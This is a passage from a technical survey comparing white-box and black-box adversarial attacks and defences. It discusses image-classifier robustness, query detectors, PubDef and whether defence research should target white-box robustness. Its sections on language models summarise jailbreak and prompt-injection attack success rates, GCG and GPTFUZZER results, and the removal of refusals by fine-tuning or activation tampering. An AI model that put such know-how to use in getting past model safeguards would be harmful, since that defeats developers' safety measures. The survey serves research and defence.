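On MNIST, Square Attack beat all three white-box attacks on eight of nine models, by between 0.6 and 5.6 percentage points. On the ninth, Square Attack and the better version of PGD both reduced accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack beat PGD with cross-entropy on seven of 28 models, but another white-box attack beat Square Attack on six of those seven. The clearest case is the Pang model, where Square Attack showed that the 89.48% was far too high, but the attack with the ratio loss reduced accuracy to 0%.

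On CIFAR-10, Square Attack beat every white-box attack only on the Xiao model, where FAB did not succeed on a single image. Each attack in the bundle does much worse than the best of the others on at least one model. The shortfall is about 12 points for PGD with the ratio loss, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for PGD with cross-entropy.

The largest gap in Square Attack's favour comes from its original paper. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked MNIST networks under an ℓ₂ limit of 2.0. Mądry and colleagues had trained these networks against ℓ∞ changes, and the networks' gradients were known to be misleading under an ℓ₂ limit. PGD left 79.6% accuracy after one run, 67.4% after ten and 59.8% after 100, with each run starting from a different random point. Square Attack left 16.7% after one run of 10,000 queries. Other black-box attacks did no better than PGD. Bandits left 80.1%, and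 SignHunter left 95.9% because it tries only a small subset of the changes allowed under this limit.

PGD can reverse some of these results with more computation. Square Attack beat a single run of PGD on all four models protected by two other defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. But PGD with up to 10,000 restarts beat Square Attack on three of the four. One MNIST model kept 62.4% accuracy against a single run of PGD, 6.1% against Square Attack and 4.1% against PGD with restarts. The single run failed on this model mostly because of unlucky starting points.

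### Why gradients help less with text

Gradients can be a poor guide for attacking language models, even when nobody has masked them. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient, which describes how the output would respond to a small change in those numbers. But a slightly changed list almost never matches a real token, so the attacker has to switch to one that does exist, which may be too far away for the gradient to apply.

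Suppose, to simplify, that a single number v represents each token and that the attacker wants to maximise v − v². The current token is at 0, where the slope is 1, so the gradient points towards larger v. A small step to 0.1 would raise the objective from 0 to 0.09. But if the nearest token in that direction is at 2, moving there lowers the objective to 2 − 4 = −2. This problem is rare with images, because each colour value has 256 closely spaced levels and a small step can land on one.

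The attacker can't try every possibility either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 different strings of 20 tokens. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, add that "the answer is harmful" is harder to express as a loss than "the classifier gives the wrong label". Attackers therefore often optimise something simpler, such as the chance that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help, but a model can agree and then say nothing harmful.

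### How four kinds of attack compare on language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content that its developer wants it to refuse. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for another user. The team used gradient-based attacks, automated search, attacks learned by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

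Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best against each defence, so their results don't fully rank the four kinds of attack, but they do allow two direct comparisons. On a selected set of scenarios, human participants succeeded in 100% and automated search in 69%. Against a defence called RPO, the learned attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient-based attack 96%. The paper has no such comparison between search and learned attacks. Overall, they rank gradient-based attacks last, calling them "still unreliable" and recommending the other three.

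Both comparisons need some caution. The human figure compares the combined efforts of many people with a single program. The difference between 96% and 98% is too small to show that gradient attacks are much weaker, at least on that defence. Still, these results contrast sharply with those for image classifiers, where, as Rando and colleagues point out, automated gradient attacks outperformed people and consistently found the worst cases.

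Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker who has no access to the model's weights. MELON is a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions. Automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time with no knowledge of the design and 95% with full knowledge.

### Comparisons that keep access levels apart

Attacks are hard to compare if they target different models. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested 16 black-box and four white-box attacks on the same five open-weight models, with the same 100 harmful requests. It tested only the black-box attacks on six hosted models, whose weights are private.

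The table shows results on the five open-weight models without any defence. The models gave harmful answers to 36.0% of the requests even without an attack, so the last two columns show how many answers each attack changed from harmless to harmful and how many it changed from harmful to harmless. GPTFUZZER and ABJAttack were the most successful of the 16 black-box attacks.

| Attack | Information used | Harmful answers | Safe answers made harmful | Harmful answers made safe |
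|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFUZZER | Answers only | 84.6% | 52.4% | 3.7% |
| ABJAttack | Answers only | 56.4% | 31.6% | 11.5% |
| IFSJ | Weights, no gradients | 72.2% | 40.3% | 3.3% |
| AutoDAN | Weights, no gradients | 60.9% | 33.7% | 8.9% |
| COLD | Weights and gradients | 27.8% | 12.3% | 20.5% |
| GCG | Weights and gradients | 8.2% | 3.8% | 31.7% |

The best attack didn't need access to the model's weights, and the two gradient-guided attacks did worst of the six. But white-box attacks did slightly better on average, producing 42.3% harmful answers compared with 36.8% for the 16 black-box attacks. That lead comes from IFSJ and AutoDAN, which use the model's internal scores to judge candidate prompts, so a white-box attacker can benefit from the weights without using gradients.

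GCG's figure probably understates what the attack can do. Its 8.2% is far below the 36.0% measured with no attack, so in this test GCG mostly made the requests less effective. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG normally evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, about 256,000 in total. Hong, Wu and colleagues list a batch size of 1, which suggests their version tried far fewer. A fair test of gradient guidance would give every attack a similar amount of computation.

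Several of the black-box attacks had a different disadvantage: they disguise the request, and the open-weight models, all fairly small, often failed to understand it. On these models, averaged over the 16 attacks, 21.2% of requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one and 20.3% went from harmful to safe. On the hosted models, the figures were 20.4% and 4.2%. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model misunderstood the requests rather than that it was safe.

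Scoring a model's answers is less certain than scoring image tests, where a label is either right or wrong. Hong, Wu and colleagues used one automated judge to score the same saved ABJAttack answers twice. When the judge was given the disguised request with each answer, it marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on which assistant model had helped write the attack. When it was given the original request instead, it marked 3% to 18% as harmful. The table uses a different judge that is given only the answer, which avoids this problem, but the researchers have not yet checked that judge against human ratings.

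### What else the weights allow

All these attacks change only the prompt, but someone who has a language model's weights can also change the model. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can undo this by training the model further (fine-tuning). An attacker can also alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. Neither method needs a clever prompt, so white-box access can matter a great deal even when gradients don't help much in writing one.

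Fine-tuning would make no sense as an attack on an image classifier because, as Rando and colleagues note, the attacker could simply train the classifier to be inaccurate. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition gate gains nothing by degrading a private copy, because the gate still runs the original. With a language model, the attacker often wants the harmful answer itself, and a modified private copy can supply it. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives customers a little of this power without showing them the weights.

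*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tests models by changing their weights and activations. Testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because nobody can try every possible input. In the paper's experiments, the success of some attacks on weights and activations correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on a few examples gave a conservative estimate of how a model would hold up against those prompts. White-box access can therefore help predict how well black-box attacks will work, even when it doesn't help to write them.

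These black-box wins don't contradict the simulation argument, because a white-box attacker could have run the same attacks on a private copy of the model. Square Attack alone reduced the Xiao model's accuracy to 20.44%, and AutoAttack, which adds three white-box attacks to it, reduced accuracy to 18.50%. An attacker who has the five open-weight language models can also run GPTFUZZER on them, so the best white-box success rate on those models is at least 84.6%. GCG's 8.2% is the result of one known algorithm with one set of settings, so it is weak evidence of how much an attacker could do with the weights.

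## Defences that depend on the model staying hidden

An attacker without the model's weights has to query the owner's service or guess from other models. The owner can therefore defend the model by making the service less informative, or by making the model unlike those the attacker can get. These defences make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them.

The three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) labels (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) correctly and (0.1, 0.4, 0.3) wrongly. If the owner hides the scores, an attacker needs more queries to find the second input, but the classifier still gets it wrong. If the owner instead changes the weights to (2, 0, 0), the first input scores 0.4, and changes of at most 0.1 per coordinate can lower that score by at most 0.2. No attacker can flip the label within that limit, although the new classifier may be less accurate on other inputs.

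### Returning only the label

Score attacks work by comparing the scores of nearby inputs. A service that returns only labels disrupts that comparison, because nearby inputs usually get the same label. This defence does not reduce the model's accuracy, but users lose the confidence scores.

Hiding the model has been a weak defence since at least 2017, when Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attack uses only the model's predicted labels, and they applied it to two commercial models from Clarifai. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* describes its results as competitive with the best gradient-based attacks on ImageNet, though the attack needs many queries.

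In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) compared how many queries the NES attack needed with scores and with only labels, each time aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the median was 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels. On ImageNet, it was 10,213 with scores, while fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000 queries. HopSkipJump, a better label-only attack, needed medians of 957 on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the two attacks used different measures of the size of a change, but much of the increase in queries seems to come from the NES method rather than the missing scores.

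Hiding the scores does nothing against a transfer attack.

### Adding noise

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds fresh random noise to every input before the model processes it. This also disrupts the comparison of nearby inputs, because each query gets different noise.

Suppose an attacker raises and lowers the first coordinate of the three-input classifier's input by 0.01. Without noise, the two scores differ by 0.04, which gives the correct slope of 2. If the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each coordinate, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 0.065. The measured slope is then 2, give or take 3.2, and has the wrong sign about 27% of the time.

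Averaging 100 repetitions would cut the error to 0.32, but the attacker would need 200 queries instead of two. Because the classifier is linear, moving the coordinate by 0.1 instead of 0.01 would be just as accurate with only two queries. In a deep network, the slope changes as the input moves, so an estimate from a longer step is less representative of the slope at the original input.

Qin and colleagues focus on the ratio of the owner's noise to the attacker's step. When both were 0.01, NES almost never failed. Attackers can respond to more noise with longer steps, but only to a limited extent, because longer steps can also make attacks fail more often. On ImageNet, lengthening the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandits from 5.0% to 25.7%.

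Their theorem supports this less firmly than they suggest. It gives an upper bound on the number of queries the attack needs, and the bound grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², where ν is the size of the noise and μ the size of the step. When ν is twice μ, the bound is about 15 times as large as it is without noise. But an upper bound doesn't prove that the attack needs that many queries, so the case for noise depends on experiments.

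More noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Qin and colleagues reduced this drop by training the model further on noisy images. They also combined noise with adversarial training, which raised robust accuracy against Square Attack by up to 23.1 percentage points.

According to *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021), noise too weak to stop white-box attacks can still work well against query attacks. The three-input classifier behaves this way. With the noise described above, it still mislabels (0.1, 0.4, 0.3) about 86% of the time, so the noise barely hinders an attacker who already knows that input.

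Djilani and colleagues describe one later defence that alters the returned scores to send attackers in the wrong direction, and another that randomises the network's hidden layers and resists query attacks better than input noise does. If the labels stay the same, altering the scores can't hinder an attacker who uses only the labels.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

A query attack sends the model many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. Li and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, looks for these near-duplicates and rejects them, which cuts off the feedback the attack needs.

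1. Round the colour values coarsely, in steps of 50 out of 255, so that tiny changes mostly disappear.
2. Put the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. (For ImageNet and MNIST, the runs contain 50 values.) A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Convert each run into a number with a hash function, which is practically impossible to reverse. The function includes a secret random value that only the owner knows.
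4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the image's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with that of any earlier query.

Two versions of the same photograph share most of their runs, while unrelated photographs share almost none. Comparing fingerprints is also much faster than comparing images. Blacklight can check a query against 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds.

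Li and colleagues tested the detector against five query attacks on four data sets. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. When the service rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Rejecting a high share of the queries was essential, because an attacker whose account is banned can open another. An earlier defence also detected every attack on CIFAR-10, but it flagged less than 2% of the queries, and between 78% and 100% of the attacks still succeeded.

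Detection gets harder as attacks need fewer queries. Li and colleagues simulated a black-box attacker who estimates every gradient perfectly and so needs only about three queries to run PGD. Blacklight detected 81% of those attacks. A transfer attack may need only one query, so there is no earlier query to match it against.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that attackers have defeated query detectors, including Blacklight, by adapting to them. The paper proposes a detector with a second test, which looks for a pattern over time in the model's scores. Attacks produce this pattern because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. The test helps distinguish attacks from harmless sequences such as surveillance camera frames, which resemble each other as closely as attack queries do. The new detector found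 all the attack sequences and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless ones, while an existing detector found 97% and raised false alarms on 42%. Even 6% could be too many for a busy service, and future attackers may adapt to this detector as well.

### Hidden preprocessing

Many services crop, shrink or compress an image before classifying it, which unintentionally hampers attackers. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* reports a sevenfold loss of effectiveness, meaning that the average change a label-only attack needed rose from 3.7 to 28.5 in Euclidean length.

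An attacker who doesn't know about the preprocessor wastes effort on changes that it discards. Suppose a service shrinks a 1,024 × 1,024 image to 224 × 224 by keeping about one pixel in 21. The attacker changes all the pixels, and about 95% of those changes never reach the classifier. If the changes are spread evenly, their combined Euclidean length should be 1,024/224 ≈ 4.6 times what it needs to be. The table shows almost exactly this increase in average length for HopSkipJump on an ImageNet network, from 3.6 to 16.5.

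| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking, averaging neighbours (bilinear) | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Sending more queries doesn't make up for not knowing the preprocessing. In tests with another label-only attack, the changes to the input stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and stayed larger than those of an attacker who knew the preprocessing.

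Attackers can identify the preprocessing by testing guesses. On models hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, identifying a common resizing method took about 49 queries on average. Searching all sizes from 200 to 800 pixels took 632 queries. The attacker has to do this only once per service.

According to the abstract, attacks that allow for preprocessing become as effective as attacks on the bare model, but the table has exceptions. With bilinear shrinking, the changes are still about 1.7 times as long as without preprocessing. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because raising the average of four pixels by one level means raising all four by one, a change of length 2. Compression by a neural network retains even more of its protective effect. With JPEG, however, an informed attacker needed smaller changes than against the bare model, perhaps because heavy compression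 had already moved the images closer to the decision boundary.

### PubDef's threat model

Noise, query detection and label-only answers all leave transfer attacks untouched. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, designed a defence for exactly that gap. They assume that the owner keeps the weights secret and uses other measures against query attacks. What remains is an attacker who

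- has full access to every public model trained for the same task,
- can't train or fine-tune a model, for lack of data, skill or money, and
- can submit adversarial inputs to the target but can't run a query attack.

This suits a service such as a login check, where a failed attempt may expose the attacker. The threat model is narrower than that of the transfer attacks described earlier, because it rules out substitute models that the attacker trains on the target's answers.

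### The game between attacker and defender

Under these assumptions, the attacker chooses a public source model and an attack algorithm, so *s* models and *a* algorithms give only *s* × *a* possible attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this choice as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy on the attacked images.

In the simple version, the defender trains one model against each attack and chooses which model to use. Suppose there are two attacks, and each model keeps 95% accuracy against the attack it was trained on and 50% against the other. If the defender always used the same model, the attacker would choose the attack that model wasn't trained against. The best strategy for both sides is to choose at random with equal probability, which gives an average accuracy of 72.5%. With real models trained against PGD attacks from four sources, the corresponding average was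 73.0%.

The defender can do better by training one model against all the attacks at once. Its loss is

L(x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(xᵢ, y),

where x is the original image, y its correct label, xᵢ the image altered by attack i, and πᵢ the weight given to that attack. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the equilibrium of this version, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried simple rules for the weights. Equal weights gave between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against the four attacks, far above the 73.0% of the simple game. In practice, picking one attack at random at each training step worked about as well as anything else on CIFAR-10.

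PubDef resembles adversarial training, except that the attacks target other models. Because these attacks don't depend on the weights being trained, the defender can compute them once, in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that PubDef takes about half as long as adversarial training over 50 passes through the data.

### Choosing the source models

Training against every public model turned out to be unnecessary. Sitawarin and colleagues grouped the models by how they had been trained: normally, against ℓ∞ changes, against ℓ₂ changes, or against corruptions such as blur. They took one source model from each group, usually the most robust, and replaced it if attacks from another model in the group did more damage. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had no suitable ℓ₂ models, so PubDef used three sources for those datasets instead of four.

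On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack was 88.6% with all four sources. It fell to 83.4% without the normal source, 80.6% without the ℓ∞ source, 60.1% without the ℓ₂ source, and 56.9% without the corruption source. Training on all 24 public models instead of four added only about one point. Awad and colleagues later found that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transfer better than those computed on ordinary ones, which is another reason to include robust sources.

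### Results against transfer attacks

For each data set, the tests combined each of 24 public models with each of 11 attack algorithms, for a total of 264 attacks. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under the most successful of the 264. The adversarially trained models are the most robust on the RobustBench leaderboard among those with the same architecture as PubDef.

| Data set | Model | No attack | Strongest transfer attack |
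|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarially trained | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef trained on at most four of the 264 attacks, but the rest did little extra damage on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.6%. On ImageNet it fell from 70.6% to 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect this is because transfer attacks occupy only a small part of the space of possible changes to an image. Changes computed on different adversarially trained models pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.23. For normally trained models the average was only 0.04, so this explanation doesn't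 account for PubDef's success against attacks from that group.

The comparison with adversarial training looks sound on CIFAR-10 but not on the other two data sets. The adversarially trained ImageNet network is a ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, and the 24 source models include a ResNet-50 from the same paper. They appear to be the same model. If so, the attacker had its exact weights, and the 36.2% is effectively a white-box result. It is close to the 34.96% robust accuracy that Djilani and colleagues list for Salman's ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 source models have a similar overlap. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 that was kept private would probably do better than 36.2% against transfer attacks, so PubDef's real advantage on ImageNet is likely smaller than 27 points.

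### Results against other attacks

When the attacker had PubDef's weights, PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. PubDef also did badly against query attacks until Sitawarin and colleagues added Qin's input noise. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack.

| Model | Noise | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
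| | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | None | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| | 0.01 | 85.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | None | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| | 0.01 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With added noise, PubDef and adversarial training are about equally robust after 1,000 queries. PubDef leads by 0.9 points at the higher noise level and trails by 0.9 points at the lower one, though Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that PubDef with noise is the most robust combination. Most of the protection comes from the noise, which raises even the undefended model's accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2%. The noise also lowers PubDef's ordinary accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 0.3 for adversarial training. PubDef's main attraction is that it barely reduces ordinary accuracy, so an owner who adds noise to protect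 against query attacks loses much of that benefit.

### Work since PubDef

Adversarially trained models have improved a great deal since the ResNet-50 in PubDef's comparison. The Swin-L network in Djilani and colleagues' benchmark has 59.56% robust accuracy on ImageNet even when the attacker has its weights. PubDef's robust accuracy is only slightly higher, at 63.0%, and holds only against attackers who don't have its weights. The comparison favours Swin-L, though, because it has nearly eight times as many weights as PubDef's ResNet-50.

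Others have tried to remove the attacker's changes before the classifier processes the image. *MAPE* (2026) trains a separate network to do this, using adversarial changes from several sources. In one comparison, it beat two older defences of the same type under all five attacks, whether the classifier was a convolutional network or a vision transformer. It hardly affected accuracy on unaltered images.

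Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, give a reason to doubt that keeping such a defence private helps much. They ran PGD through one public purifier, a diffusion model that cleans up images, and tried the results on eight other purifiers, including other diffusion models, simple filters and JPEG compression. With changes of at most 4/255 and no queries to the targets, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of images on average.

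The attacker in this experiment knew the exact classifier, because Wang and colleagues used the same one behind every purifier to isolate the purifier's effect. A service with a private classifier would be harder to attack. The researchers argue that the shared classifier can't explain the whole result, because attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion models.

Their experiments don't cover PubDef, but the same concern applies. If one owner published a PubDef model, attackers could use it as a substitute for private PubDef models, which may have similar weaknesses. PubDef's original tests don't rule this out, because none of the 24 source models was a PubDef model.

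### If the weights leak

Once attackers have the weights, returning only labels gives no protection, because attackers can compute the scores themselves. A query detector would receive only the finished adversarial example, because attackers can build it on their own copy of the model. The service can still add noise to its inputs, but attackers can look for examples that work despite the noise. They can also identify ordinary preprocessing in a few hundred queries or fewer. PubDef's accuracy falls to 0% under white-box PGD.

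Adversarial training keeps its value if the weights leak, because its developers measure robustness against attackers who already have them. Under such attacks, Salman's ResNet-50 has about 35% accuracy on ImageNet. If attackers have PubDef's weights with probability p, its expected accuracy under attack is roughly 63.0% × (1 − p), which is higher than 35% as long as p is below about 44%. That threshold would be lower if the owner also kept the adversarially trained model private, and it would fall to about 5% if the comparison were with Swin-L instead of the ResNet-50.

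If a PubDef model leaks, its owner could train a new one and add the leaked model to the public source models that the new one is trained against. It is an open question whether the new model would resist attacks computed on the leaked one, since the two would share nearly all of their training.

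## Whether defence research should aim first at white-box robustness

Researchers disagree about whether to put most of their effort into defences that fail once the weights leak, though such a defence can still suit a particular service. Aiming for white-box robustness means trying to raise robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the weights and every part of the defence. The black-box target is robust accuracy against an attacker who lacks the weights and has a stated query budget, kind of output and choice of substitute models. A model that truly meets the white-box target also meets the black-box one for the same system and perturbation set, so everyone would choose it if it had no drawbacks. The dispute is about how serious the drawbacks are and whether aiming for white-box robustness produces defences that work.

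The choice of first target depends partly on what the research is for. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to study adversarial examples: to stop attackers, to learn how badly a system can behave in rare conditions, and to compare machine perception with human perception. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a deliberate search using the weights may find one quickly. Whether a real attacker could get the weights doesn't matter for finding the worst case or comparing machines with people, so the case for a black-box target concerns only security.

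### Secrecy

The usual argument for the white-box target comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon restated this as "the enemy knows the system". People use a cipher design for years and in many places, so eventually someone captures a machine, bribes a clerk or works out the method. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and say that a defender can't reasonably expect the defence algorithm to stay secret, even against black-box attackers.

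Opponents can accept all of this, because Kerckhoffs's principle lets the defender keep a key secret. They can publish the architecture, the training method and the defence, treat the weights as the key, and train new weights after a leak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is compatible with this position, because it says a compelling threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access, but not necessarily the weights. So Kerckhoffs's principle rules out defences that depend on a secret algorithm, but it doesn't by itself require a white-box target.

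To serve as a key, a model's weights would need two properties that Carlini and colleagues expect of a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace them easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about them through queries. Weights do poorly on both counts. A bank whose encryption key is stolen can generate another in a fraction of a second, and the old key is no help in finding the new one. A company whose model is stolen has to train another, and adversarial examples computed on the old model will often fool the new one because the two share their data and training method.

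An attacker who tries to extract the model learns something about its weights from every answer. Exact recovery from labels took billions of queries even for tiny networks, but attackers don't need the exact weights. Papernot and colleagues trained a useful substitute for a digit classifier with a few thousand labels, and Square Attack works without the weights. Cryptographers would call a signature scheme broken if anyone could forge a bank's signature using a few hundred test messages, even if the bank's key stayed secret.

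Some researchers have tried to protect classifiers with a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, make the classifier and the defence public and keep only the key secret. They report that this works against the best-known attacks in black-box and grey-box tests. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before the model receives it, so a thief who has the weights but not the key can't run the whole system privately. However, changing the key requires retraining the model, so the key is no easier to replace than the weights. The key also does little against an attacker who can query the service, because the service applies the key to every query, including the attacker's.

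The better argument for relying on secrecy is practical. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that an attacker usually has to break into a company's computers before they can use its model's weights to attack the model. A robust model is then a second line of defence, and the company may do better to spend its money on securing its computers.

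That holds for a company that trains its own model and keeps it private, but many products now start from a model that anyone can download. In November 2026, the news site The Record covered an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as users of Chinese models with public weights. They found that both start-ups and large firms choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including one that it fine-tuned to summarise support cases.

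An attacker can download the base model of such a product but not the fine-tuned version. The base model is an unusually good substitute, though it doesn't give full white-box access. It has the target's architecture, and fine-tuning often changes the weights only a little, so attacks computed on it will probably transfer well unless the company retrained it heavily. Raff and colleagues similarly point out that so many image classifiers start from the same few networks trained on ImageNet that an outsider can guess some of their details.

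The attacker still has to find out which base model a product uses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track, which gives companies that use them some accidental protection. But the committee also recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and attackers could read this list if companies published it.

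### Realism

Kevin Eykholt, a researcher at IBM, argues that researchers should evaluate defences against black-box attackers instead of white-box ones. In the abstract of a talk, *Revisiting the adversarial machine learning threat landscape*, he says that defences built for white-box attackers usually fail against black-box ones, because they hide adversarial examples from gradient methods without making the model any better at classifying them. Security engineers usually plan for the strongest attacker because they assume that whatever stops a strong attack will also stop a weak one, and Eykholt thinks this habit has misled machine learning researchers.

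The failure Eykholt describes is real, but it comes from inadequate testing. A defence that loses to a query attack was never robust to white-box attackers, since they could run the same attack on a private copy of the model. White-box tests should therefore include query attacks, as Croce and Hein's AutoAttack does. Dropping white-box tests would hide other weaknesses. For example, a tester who used only the query attack NES would have ranked random self-ensemble above adversarial training. Eykholt is right about incentives, though. If reviewers accept a good PGD score as proof of robustness, researchers will produce models that defeat PGD but may not resist other attacks.

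A different objection is that real attackers don't behave like the ones in research papers. Apruzzese and colleagues titled a 2023 paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", and according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) goes further for network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of hacking in network traffic. It argues that outsiders have neither the detector's weights nor a way to query it, and that they can't change traffic features freely because the features depend on each other. On this view, the most practical attacks are blind changes that need no knowledge of the model, and defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks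 and little benefit in this field.

This is a strong argument about intrusion detectors, but it doesn't support aiming for the usual kind of black-box robustness. If attackers can't query the detector, robustness to Square Attack is as useless to the detector's owner as robustness to PGD.

An attacker also doesn't need gradients to find adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers attackers who use fuzzing, which means trying many random changes and keeping those that help. It models them as running the same kind of search as GCG, a gradient-based attack, but picking candidates at random. Square Attack is also based on random search.

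Raff and colleagues make the broadest case, arguing that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are unlikely or because a company can stop them more cheaply outside the model. They rate each combination of three attack types and three levels of access. For evasion attacks, which alter an input to get a wrong answer, they rate white-box access "impractical" and both grey-box and black-box access "realistic". The ratings rest largely on their own judgement. They also define a white-box attacker as someone who has a copy of the training data as well as the model. PGD doesn't need the training data, so the "impractical" rating is weak evidence about an attacker who has only downloaded the weights.

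Their eight case studies are more persuasive. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Requiring people to register in person and sign with a cryptographic key would have been a more sensible remedy than a more robust classifier. In another, researchers printed a pattern to wear on a hat so that face recognition would fail, but the pattern would draw a human guard's attention to the wearer.

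By contrast, Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the only viable remedies in the case of the antivirus program Cylance, because anyone could obtain the product and study it at home. Outsiders took it apart, found which pieces of text its whitelist treated as signs of a harmless file, and added them to malware. Across the eight cases, Raff and colleagues find that robust models help most after a data theft or when a company has to ship the model to its users. Attackers can get white-box access in both situations, so the paper supports aiming for white-box robustness in the deployments that it says need robustness most.

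### Attacks on real cloud services

Even black-box attacks may be harder in practice than research papers suggest. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström argue this in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025), first circulated in 2022 as *Distributed Black-box Attack*. Papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but most of those tests ran on the researchers' own computers and gave the attacker advantages that a real service would not.

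- Some tests added the changes after the image had been shrunk to the classifier's input size. A real attacker sends the full image, which has far more pixels to search, and may not know what size the classifier uses.
- Some ignored file formats. Services such as Google Cloud Vision accept JPEG files, and lossy compression can erase part of a small change.
- Bandits, as published, sends colour values below 0 or above 255 while it estimates gradients. A service would reject those images.

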